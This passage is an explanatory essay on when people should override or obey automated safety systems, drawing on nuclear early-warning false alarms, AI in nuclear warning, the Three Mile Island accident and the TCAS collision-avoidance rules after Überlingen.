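On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). NORAD had to confirm the report before contacting President Eisenhower and launching bombers, so its staff called Greenland to have someone check the radar. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon, according to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*. An attack also made little sense, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

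Planners had intended the radar chain to give at least 15 minutes' warning, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. The staff quickly recognised that the warning was false. They had no warning satellites to consult, since those came about a decade later. The figure of 99.9 per cent could cover only the errors that the designers had thought of, which did not include those caused by the moon.

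### Exercise data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they followed the procedure for a mass attack and began to alert others and verify the warning. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

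Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally, yet none had detected the missiles on the screens. They could see this because they received satellite data and some radar data directly as well as through NORAD. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

A simulated attack, part of a software test, had reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, the military built a separate test site for $16 million.

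Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, but the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Brown told Carter that none of them did. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had access to the military's records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

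The best-known story about this night comes from Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. He called a third time to say it was a false alarm, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. Gates's account is second-hand, and he may have attached it to the wrong alarm. The hour fits the June 1980 alert well, and so does the number 2,200, because a faulty chip was then turning zeros into twos.

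### The failed chip, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, so he sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed missiles from Soviet territory.

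Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts rejected the data within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the sequence did not look like an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Closing the incident took about half an hour, judging by the chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference triggers precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

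NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that NORAD's crew, the people best qualified to explain the false data, had no way to inspect the messages they were sending.

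NORAD then gave its crew a display of outgoing messages and changed the format of the line tests. SAC required its duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and that starting the engines was prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Starting an engine is easy to reverse, so it can be the right decision even when the evidence is weak. The danger is that the other side may see the alert and respond with its own. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

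### Petrov, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The computers reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the rules required officers to go by the computer's output but set no limit on how long they could think before reporting an attack. Within minutes he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

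His best-known reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The small number was good evidence against an all-out attack, but Soviet leaders also feared a sudden strike on themselves. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system they developed largely because of that fear. A strike on the leadership could begin with a few missiles, so the number was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it first appears.

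Petrov also pointed out that no radar had confirmed the launches. But in the first few minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack, because the missiles would still have been below their horizon. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence of a false alarm only later. Petrov recalled feeling relieved after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

Petrov's best reason for judging the warning false may have been his distrust of the satellite system, which had only recently entered service. Nobody yet knew how often it gave false alarms, so the high reliability rating on his screen deserved little weight.

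His accounts differ on how sure he was. He spoke of a gut feeling in a 1999 interview, elsewhere he put the odds at about even, and in 2013 he said he had never been completely certain. In other tellings, the decision sounds like a calm deduction. He gave these interviews many years later and may have sincerely reconstructed his reasons, like the airline pilots after the false engine fire.

Petrov decided what to tell headquarters but controlled no missiles. By his own account, nobody at headquarters would have questioned a report of an attack. That report would still have had to pass through the military command to the political leaders, and the radars would have had time to confirm or contradict it. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that nobody could have decided to launch based on a single source of data. But the mission had an interest in making the Soviet system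 look safe, and relations with Washington were very tense at the time of the false alarm, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov removed a serious risk at an early stage, but nobody can say how likely a launch would have been without him.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Russian procedure was to pass such a warning up to the president, and Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Radar crews kept tracking the rocket, and within minutes it was clear that it was not heading for Russia.

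Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how serious the episode was, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it. Forwarding Norway's letter to the crews could have prevented any danger more easily than better judgement or a second sensor, because the rocket was real and flew much like a missile.

### Did people or the two-sensor rule stop these alarms?

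| False warning | Evidence from sensors | Other evidence | Time taken to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | A check of the radar itself | Khrushchev was in New York | Short |
| Exercise data, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Little needed | Under 6 minutes |
| Failed chip, 1980 | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | The numbers made no sense | Minutes |
| Petrov, 1983 | No radar confirmation, but it was too early to expect any | Only five missiles, and a new system | Minutes |
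| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The rocket's continuing track | Advance notice, which had not reached the crews | Minutes |

Only Petrov's case seems to have depended on which officer was on duty. In 1979 and 1980, almost any trained officer would have rejected the warning, because the sensors plainly contradicted the screens. At Thule, anyone who followed the procedure would have called Greenland. But Petrov thought that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, might have reported an attack.

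The American cases therefore support the two-sensor rule more strongly than they support human intuition. People still have to apply the rule, however. On 3 June 1980, SAC's duty officer followed his instructions and alerted the bombers despite hearing that NORAD saw no missiles. SAC added the comparison to those instructions only after the second false alert.

### Do these cases show that a human should stay in the loop?

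None of these warnings came from a real attack, so they can show how often people reject false warnings but not how often they would reject a true one. A recorded message that answered "false alarm" to every warning would have been right every time. It would also have been right about all 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated in 1979 and early 1980.

Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion after the officers had decided that the data was wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Drills can test this to some extent, but they can also cause false alarms, as a simulated attack did in November 1979. In March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data twice entered the system as real, once because an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position.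 The staff caught both errors at the first conference.

The record also includes only crises that the world survived. If one false warning had led to a nuclear war, there might be no literature on how well officers handle them. Five well-known cases ended safely, which could mean that the risk of war in each was very small. But even if the risk in each was one in ten, all five would end safely 59 per cent of the time. Other cases may still be secret. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis were almost unknown for many years.

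Brown took the 1979 alarm as proof that the system corrected its errors. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks such confidence is misplaced. He argues that a false alert could have turned out far worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. During a test, the sensors would detect a real launch, and in a crisis, officers would already think an attack more likely.

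Missing a real attack would also be worse for some countries than for others. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it loses relatively little by waiting for better evidence. A country that relies on missiles in silos may feel it has to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, believed that US plans for launching under attack had weakened the safeguards against acting on a false warning. The case for requiring a person's approval is strongest where a country's forces and plans give that person time to wait.

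### AI in nuclear warning

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence act passed the following month makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that a person act to carry out the president's decision. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing that decision. None of these commitments specifies how closely a person must examine a machine's report.

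Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that human control over the final decision is not enough. She points out that AI already helps with intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. It could shape how leaders see a threat long before they have to decide, or leave them so little time that they have to rely on it. She wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews that cover AI. Her argument also applies to simpler technology. In June 1980, people made every decision at SAC, but they still started bomber engines because a 46-cent chip failed.

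The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that leaders in a nuclear crisis are likely to fall back on fast, intuitive thinking, grow numb to very large numbers of deaths, and let national security outweigh every other consideration. Much of their evidence comes from experiments and surveys on ordinary people, because researchers cannot study presidents under attack. If they are right, requiring a person to approve a launch may be a weaker safeguard than a rule that keeps false warnings from reaching that person.

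Others hope that AI can reduce false alarms. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier missiles, or detect when a sensor is failing. She warns that such systems may lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is an attack, and that officers may rely on them too much.

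Software of this kind would have helped with only some of the five false warnings. Comparing heat signatures might have ruled out the sunlit clouds of 1983. The software would probably have done little in November 1979, when the data came from a simulated attack, and nothing in June 1980, when the equipment that sent the messages was faulty. Engineers dealt with that fault by adding ordinary error-checking codes. Nobody had foreseen the moonrise, so the training data would probably have contained no examples of it.

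A filter that removes false tracks can also remove a true one, and developers can measure that error only with test launches and simulations. How developers present the results also matters. In June 1980, officers at SAC could compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors. If software merges the satellite and radar data into a single score, and officers see only the score, they lose that comparison even though a person still makes the decision.

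## What did Three Mile Island teach about overriding automatic safety systems?

Unlike the people who overruled false warnings of nuclear attack, the operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, were wrong to override an automatic system. On 28 March 1979, the system began pumping emergency cooling water into a reactor that was losing water, and the operators cut the flow back less than three minutes later. The core overheated, which damaged the fuel and led to a release of radioactive gas.

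### From the stuck valve to the cut in cooling

In this type of reactor, water carries heat from the core to steam generators, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser holds water with steam above it. The crew used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole system was full.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The fuel continued to give off heat from radioactive decay, so it still needed cooling.

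So far the reactor had responded normally. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that power to the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

As water and steam escaped, the pressure fell. After two minutes, the low pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which together injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. But the water level in the pressuriser kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued an early notice of the accident. The notice, *Reactor Scram Followed by a Safety Injection at Three Mile Island*, records that the emergency cooling equipment had started and worked properly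 before the crew turned it off.

The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. and took almost another hour to restore full injection. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of the system's capacity. The leak averaged 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the emergency pumps supplied when they started. If the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have remained minor.

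### A gauge that rose as the water ran out

Frederick told investigators that the rising level made him think the pumps were adding too much water and would soon leave the system "solid", or completely full. Operators had learnt in training to prevent this. Water hardly compresses, so without steam to compress instead, a little extra water can raise the pressure sharply, which makes it hard to control and may damage the system.

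The water level in the pressuriser is a good guide to the amount of water in the system only if there is no steam elsewhere in it. After about five and a half minutes, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was emptying. An overfull system and one with this kind of leak were therefore both likely to produce a high level. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the high level should hardly have affected anyone's judgement about which problem they had.

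A high water level combined with low pressure was much better evidence of a leak than of overfilling, which would have raised the pressure. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and later said he had never seen the two together. The crew also had other evidence of a leak.

| Sign | What it meant | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| The drain pipe from the relief valve reached 285°F | The valve was open | Blamed a small existing leak and leftover heat |
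| An alarm at 4:11 for high water in the reactor building's sump | A leak or a break | Did not connect it with the relief valve |
| A high neutron count at 4:20 | Steam in the core | Did not recognise it |
| Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps after 5:00 | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | Shut them down to protect them |

The crew should have been able to tell from the pipe temperature that the relief valve was open. One written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, later found readings of about 198°F in the logs. The crew was used to temperatures at which they should already have closed the backup valve, so a higher reading did not alarm them.

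About 100 alarms sounded within minutes. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". This problem differed from the cry-wolf effect because even a true alarm can be useless. Many of these alarms would probably have sounded after any sudden shutdown, so the crew could not use them to determine whether there was also a leak. The sump alarm could have alerted them to the leak, but it sounded among many others.

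### Too little trust in the pumps, too much in the gauge

The crew at Three Mile Island wrongly overrode a correct automatic action. The airline pilots in Mosier's experiment made the opposite error when they followed a false fire message and shut down an engine. The Three Mile Island crew overrode the pumps because they trusted a gauge and a light, so the accident doesn't show that operators should simply trust machines more. They also fitted later evidence to the danger they expected, as the crew of USS Vincennes did.

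The training had also drawn the crew's attention to the lesser danger. In terms of the gas detector example, F was the trouble from an overfull system, and M was the damage from an uncovered core. Because M was so much larger, stopping the pumps made sense only if the crew could be nearly certain that the core had enough water.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made the same mistake when a relief valve stuck. Derivan, the shift supervisor there, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that for the first 20 minutes he and his crew responded almost exactly as the Three Mile Island crew later would. Then he realised what was happening and changed his response. The similarity between the two crews' responses makes individual carelessness a poor explanation for Three Mile Island.

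Derivan's success was partly luck, because his reactor was running at very low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned colleagues that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. He proposed that operators stop the pumps only when the water was below its boiling point and the pressuriser showed at least a normal level. The company did not give this rule to the crew at Three Mile Island before their accident.

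### Written conditions for stopping the pumps

Eight days after the accident, the NRC issued such a rule to plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. In *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the NRC told them to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. If low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators had to keep them running until the plant met one of two conditions:

- Both pumps of a separate low-pressure system had each been delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
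- The emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes, and the water throughout the main pipes was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators could not maintain that margin after stopping the pumps, they had to restart them.

Frederick's decision would have failed both conditions. The first emergency pump had run for two and a half minutes, and by the sixth minute of the accident the water was boiling, so there was no margin. A crew that followed the rule would have left the pumps on even if it did not know that a valve had stuck.

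Engineers call these instructions symptom-based procedures. With older procedures, a crew had to work out what had gone wrong and then look up the response, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. With a symptom-based procedure, the crew starts from readings such as temperature and pressure and follows steps to keep the core cool whatever the cause. Someone still has to find the cause eventually, such as an open valve, because pumping in water does not fix it.

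The NRC soon had to qualify its ban on overrides. Nine days after the first bulletin, *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) set the same conditions for plants with Westinghouse reactors but allowed operators to override a safety system if keeping it running would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the steel vessel that holds the core. A later bulletin changed the rule for Babcock & Wilcox reactors to take the vessel into account, and *Bulletin 79-08* included the exception in its instructions for boiling-water reactors.

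The exception is sensible because a rule that forced operators to keep pumping until the vessel cracked would be dangerous. But it again relies on the kind of judgement that failed at Three Mile Island, since Frederick could have said that a solid system was unsafe. The 20-minute and 50-degree criteria leave much less room for interpretation. The NRC also told operators not to act on a single reading when others could confirm it, and required procedures that listed the signs of an open relief valve.

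Plants also had to provide each shift with a technical adviser to assess the state of the reactor while others operated it. The accident offers some support for this requirement. During a telephone call at about 6 a.m., Babcock & Wilcox's site representative asked whether the backup valve was shut. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift with closing it, but he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Someone who had just arrived may have ended the leak, but Kunder had also come to the problem fresh, more than an hour earlier, and had not found it.

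### Half an hour without help

Designers can avoid some of these decisions by building a plant that stays safe at first without operator action. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors that for about 30 minutes after the first indication that a plant needs protection, its safety case should not depend on an operator starting, moderating or disabling a safety system.

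This rule governs what designers may assume and does not require operators to wait half an hour before acting. Its logic is that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and that they are likely to do this badly amid 100 alarms. The word "disabling" matters because of what happened at Three Mile Island. If emergency pumps would soon damage a plant unless somebody stopped them, the crew would have a good reason to intervene while they were still confused, but at a plant that meets the British guidance they would not have that reason.

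The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency identified the need for a time criterion for operator actions in 1978, before the accident, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to some events. The standard that followed, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets minimum response times for designers to use in their calculations. If a plant needs a faster response, its designers have to automate it or redesign the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that these times include conservative margins, so they are not estimates of how fast a good crew can work. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track the time each action requires.

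Derivan understood his problem after about 20 minutes, so a 30-minute allowance would have been enough for him. The crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to close the backup valve. A time allowance therefore works best together with conditions for stopping the pumps, because these conditions protect the core even if the crew's diagnosis is still wrong after 30 minutes.

### Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and AI advice

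Control rooms can also rank alarms by urgency, so that a sump alarm stands out from the rest. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and their colleagues tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three equipment failures.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe four equal groups of 23:

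| Group | Alarms | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked, all white | On paper |
| 2 | Ranked in red, orange and yellow | On paper |
| 3 | Ranked | On screen |
| 4 | Ranked | On screen, with suggestions from an AI system |

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that participants with unranked alarms took longer to react and respond than the others. They also opened more plant diagrams than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. Some chose the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical, and found the right one only after the first had failed. The researchers do not report the length of the delay, so the study supports ranking alarms but does not show how much time it saves.

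Ranking the alarms did not stop participants from responding to less important ones. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to focus only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed them. The participants were students with an hour's training, who may also have found it hard to leave an alarm unanswered, so experienced operators might do better.

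The case for putting procedures on a screen is weaker. Participants with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated their instructions slightly higher on average than the other groups did. These ratings measure opinion, and Amazu and colleagues left performance for later analysis. Screens also create new opportunities for error. One participant meant to close a diagram but pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue.

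Many participants with the AI system preferred the on-screen procedures to its suggestions. Some turned to it only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. People under time pressure also depended more on an aid in experiments by Rice and colleagues. Other participants tried to follow both the AI's suggestions and the procedures, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. An operator who asks an AI system for a second opinion may therefore need a rule about which to follow if it disagrees with the written procedure.

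The logic of the British guidance also applies to an operator with an AI adviser, so a designer could not count on the AI's advice, however good, to save a plant in the first half hour.

### When no procedure fits

Crews can use symptom-based procedures without knowing the cause of a problem, but the procedures depend on working instruments and equipment. In 2011, a tsunami cut off nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the crews lost many of the readings that such procedures rely on. Afterwards, regulators working through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2014) reviewed accident procedures and emergency decision-making. They also considered guidance on instruments and on extreme measures for when the usual steps were no longer possible.

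The 30-minute allowance has the same weakness because it gives people time to think only if the automatic systems keep working. An event the designers did not foresee may disable those systems and force the crew to make decisions immediately.

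## When must a flight crew obey an alert?

The pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute to act, whereas designers of nuclear plants try to give operators half an hour before anyone has to act. International rules require the pilots to obey the collision alert without checking it first, and a similar rule applies to warnings of high ground.

### How the collision warning works

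Large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It sends out a radio signal once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. A computer then estimates how soon each one will be at its closest (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*).

Pilots hear "traffic, traffic" if a collision could follow within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude. This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It gives an instruction such as "climb, climb", and a display shows how fast to climb.

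The computer compares a climb with a descent, allowing in each case five seconds for the pilot to respond and then a gentle acceleration to 1,500 feet a minute. It selects the direction that would leave the aircraft further apart, then the smallest change in vertical speed that would give enough separation. TCAS never calls for a turn, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange data so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both computers pick the same direction, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its instruction.

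### Why both crews have to obey

A good decision by one pilot is enough to avoid a mountain, but avoiding another aircraft also requires the other crew to do something different. If both crews descend, they can collide even though each decision was sensible on its own.

Suppose two crews must each choose between climbing and descending without coordination, and each picks the better direction for its position 90 per cent of the time. They will move the same way whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 18 per cent of encounters. If they instead receive coordinated advisories, and each crew follows them 99 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, they will move the same way in only 2 per cent of encounters. If one crew always obeys and the other relies on its own judgement, which is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure is 10 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore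 depends on both crews obeying.

The 90 per cent figure is too high when the aircraft are at nearly the same height, because neither crew can then tell which of them should climb. Crews choosing independently may do little better than chance.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

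| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew hears "climb" and the Boeing crew hears "descend"; the Tupolev crew starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | The Boeing crew hears "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent to the controller, who does not hear it |
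| 8 | The Tupolev crew hears "increase climb" |

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew received the instruction to descend. A simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately.

Three seconds after the Tupolev's advisory, its copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the column, but pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot again said that they should climb, but he had no official role on that flight and nobody acted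 on his objection.

The Tupolev crew's decision to descend was understandable. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so the Tupolev would have cleared the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Tupolev's advisory to climb was strong evidence that the Boeing's crew had just received an advisory to descend, and the Tupolev's pilots did not take this into account. The BFU thinks they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

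The controller had less information than TCAS. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. He was also handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency, and maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

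The rules were unclear about whether the crew should obey the TCAS advisory or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but also named the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". Training guidance from 1997 more clearly advised pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow the advisory. ICAO (2002), the United Nations aviation agency, reproduced this guidance in a letter to its member states. The BFU listed the contradictory rules as a cause of the accident, alongside the crew's manoeuvre and the controller's late instruction.

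### The earlier near-collision and the new rule

Much the same thing had happened over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two Japan Airlines flight numbers and told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then directed the 747 to climb and a DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

This time the pilots could see each other. According to FlightGlobal, the DC-10's pilot reversed his descent and the 747's pilot steepened his. The violent manoeuvre injured 88 passengers and 12 crew members on the 747, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). FlightGlobal puts the distance between the aircraft at 10 metres, while Aviation Safety Network gives 105 to 165 metres horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically.

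Eyesight therefore prevented a collision after one pilot had overridden an advisory, but that is not a strong argument for leaving the choice to pilots. At night, a pilot can see another aircraft's lights without being able to judge its height or path. The Tupolev's commander said he had the other aircraft in sight nearly a minute before the collision.

Japan reported on its case in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen accident, and urged ICAO to have pilots comply with advisories. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. ICAO (2003) then adopted new requirements for airlines' TCAS procedures and training, which applied from November 2003. Under ICAO's proposed wording, pilots must respond to an advisory at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless responding would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Stall, windshear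 and ground proximity warnings take precedence over advisories.

The ban on opposite manoeuvres is important even when a crew has a good reason not to comply, because going the opposite way can cancel the effect of the other crew's manoeuvre. If the crew stays level instead, it adds nothing to the separation, but the other crew's manoeuvre can still work.

A EUROCONTROL (2007) bulletin describes a case where the rule worked. A controller told a Boeing 737 crew to climb immediately, just before TCAS instructed them to descend and an Airbus A320 crew to climb. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft were 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart at their closest.

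Controllers have a matching rule not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot has reported an advisory, but this rule depends on a radio message. At Überlingen, the Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the crew did not report the descent until 23 seconds after the advisory. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to send advisories to controllers.

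Some of the old ambiguity remains. In a later circular, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for an immediate response but still describes TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, the word the BFU had criticised.

### Do crews comply?

Between June 2005 and January 2006, Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory at MIT used radar to record 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. Only 13 per cent of responses to climb advisories were as fast and strong as the TCAS calculation requires. In 63 per cent, the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24 per cent they moved in the opposite direction.

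These figures probably exaggerate the danger. Controllers in the United States often let pilots keep their own distance from aircraft they can see, which sets off advisories that would be rare in Europe. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of the pilots who moved the opposite way had the other aircraft in sight. The radar also recorded positions only every five seconds, so it could time a five-second response only roughly. Even a pilot who obeys can miss the standard, as the Boeing's captain did at Überlingen when he switched off the autopilot within about two seconds but took 12 more seconds to reach the required rate of descent.

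Manoeuvring against an advisory is still dangerous, because both aircraft can end up climbing or descending together, as happened at Überlingen. TCAS can reverse its advisories during an encounter, and a reversal there would have matched what the Tupolev crew was already doing. But the software calculated the Tupolev's path as if its crew were climbing, so it predicted adequate separation until the last few seconds. It also prevented a reversal while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height. European researchers identified ten cases, including Überlingen, where a crew went against an advisory, no reversal came, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. They estimated that this problem would cause a collision in Europe about once every four years.

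Engineers wrote version 7.1 of the software to deal with this. It monitors whether the aircraft is following its advisory and can reverse the advisory if not, according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) describes another change, which replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old wording meant that pilots had to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some increased it. Such advisories made up nearly two thirds of the European total, and retraining had not solved the problem. At least some pilots therefore disobeyed because they misunderstood the instruction, and clearer wording was a better remedy than a stricter rule.

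Compliance remained poor years later. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) concluded from radar recordings of the busiest part of European airspace that pilots often did not fly advisories correctly. Some aircraft flew every day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) warn that simulations can underestimate the risk of collision if they assume pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. An average compliance rate may hide a group of encounters where pilots seldom respond.

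### Letting the autopilot respond

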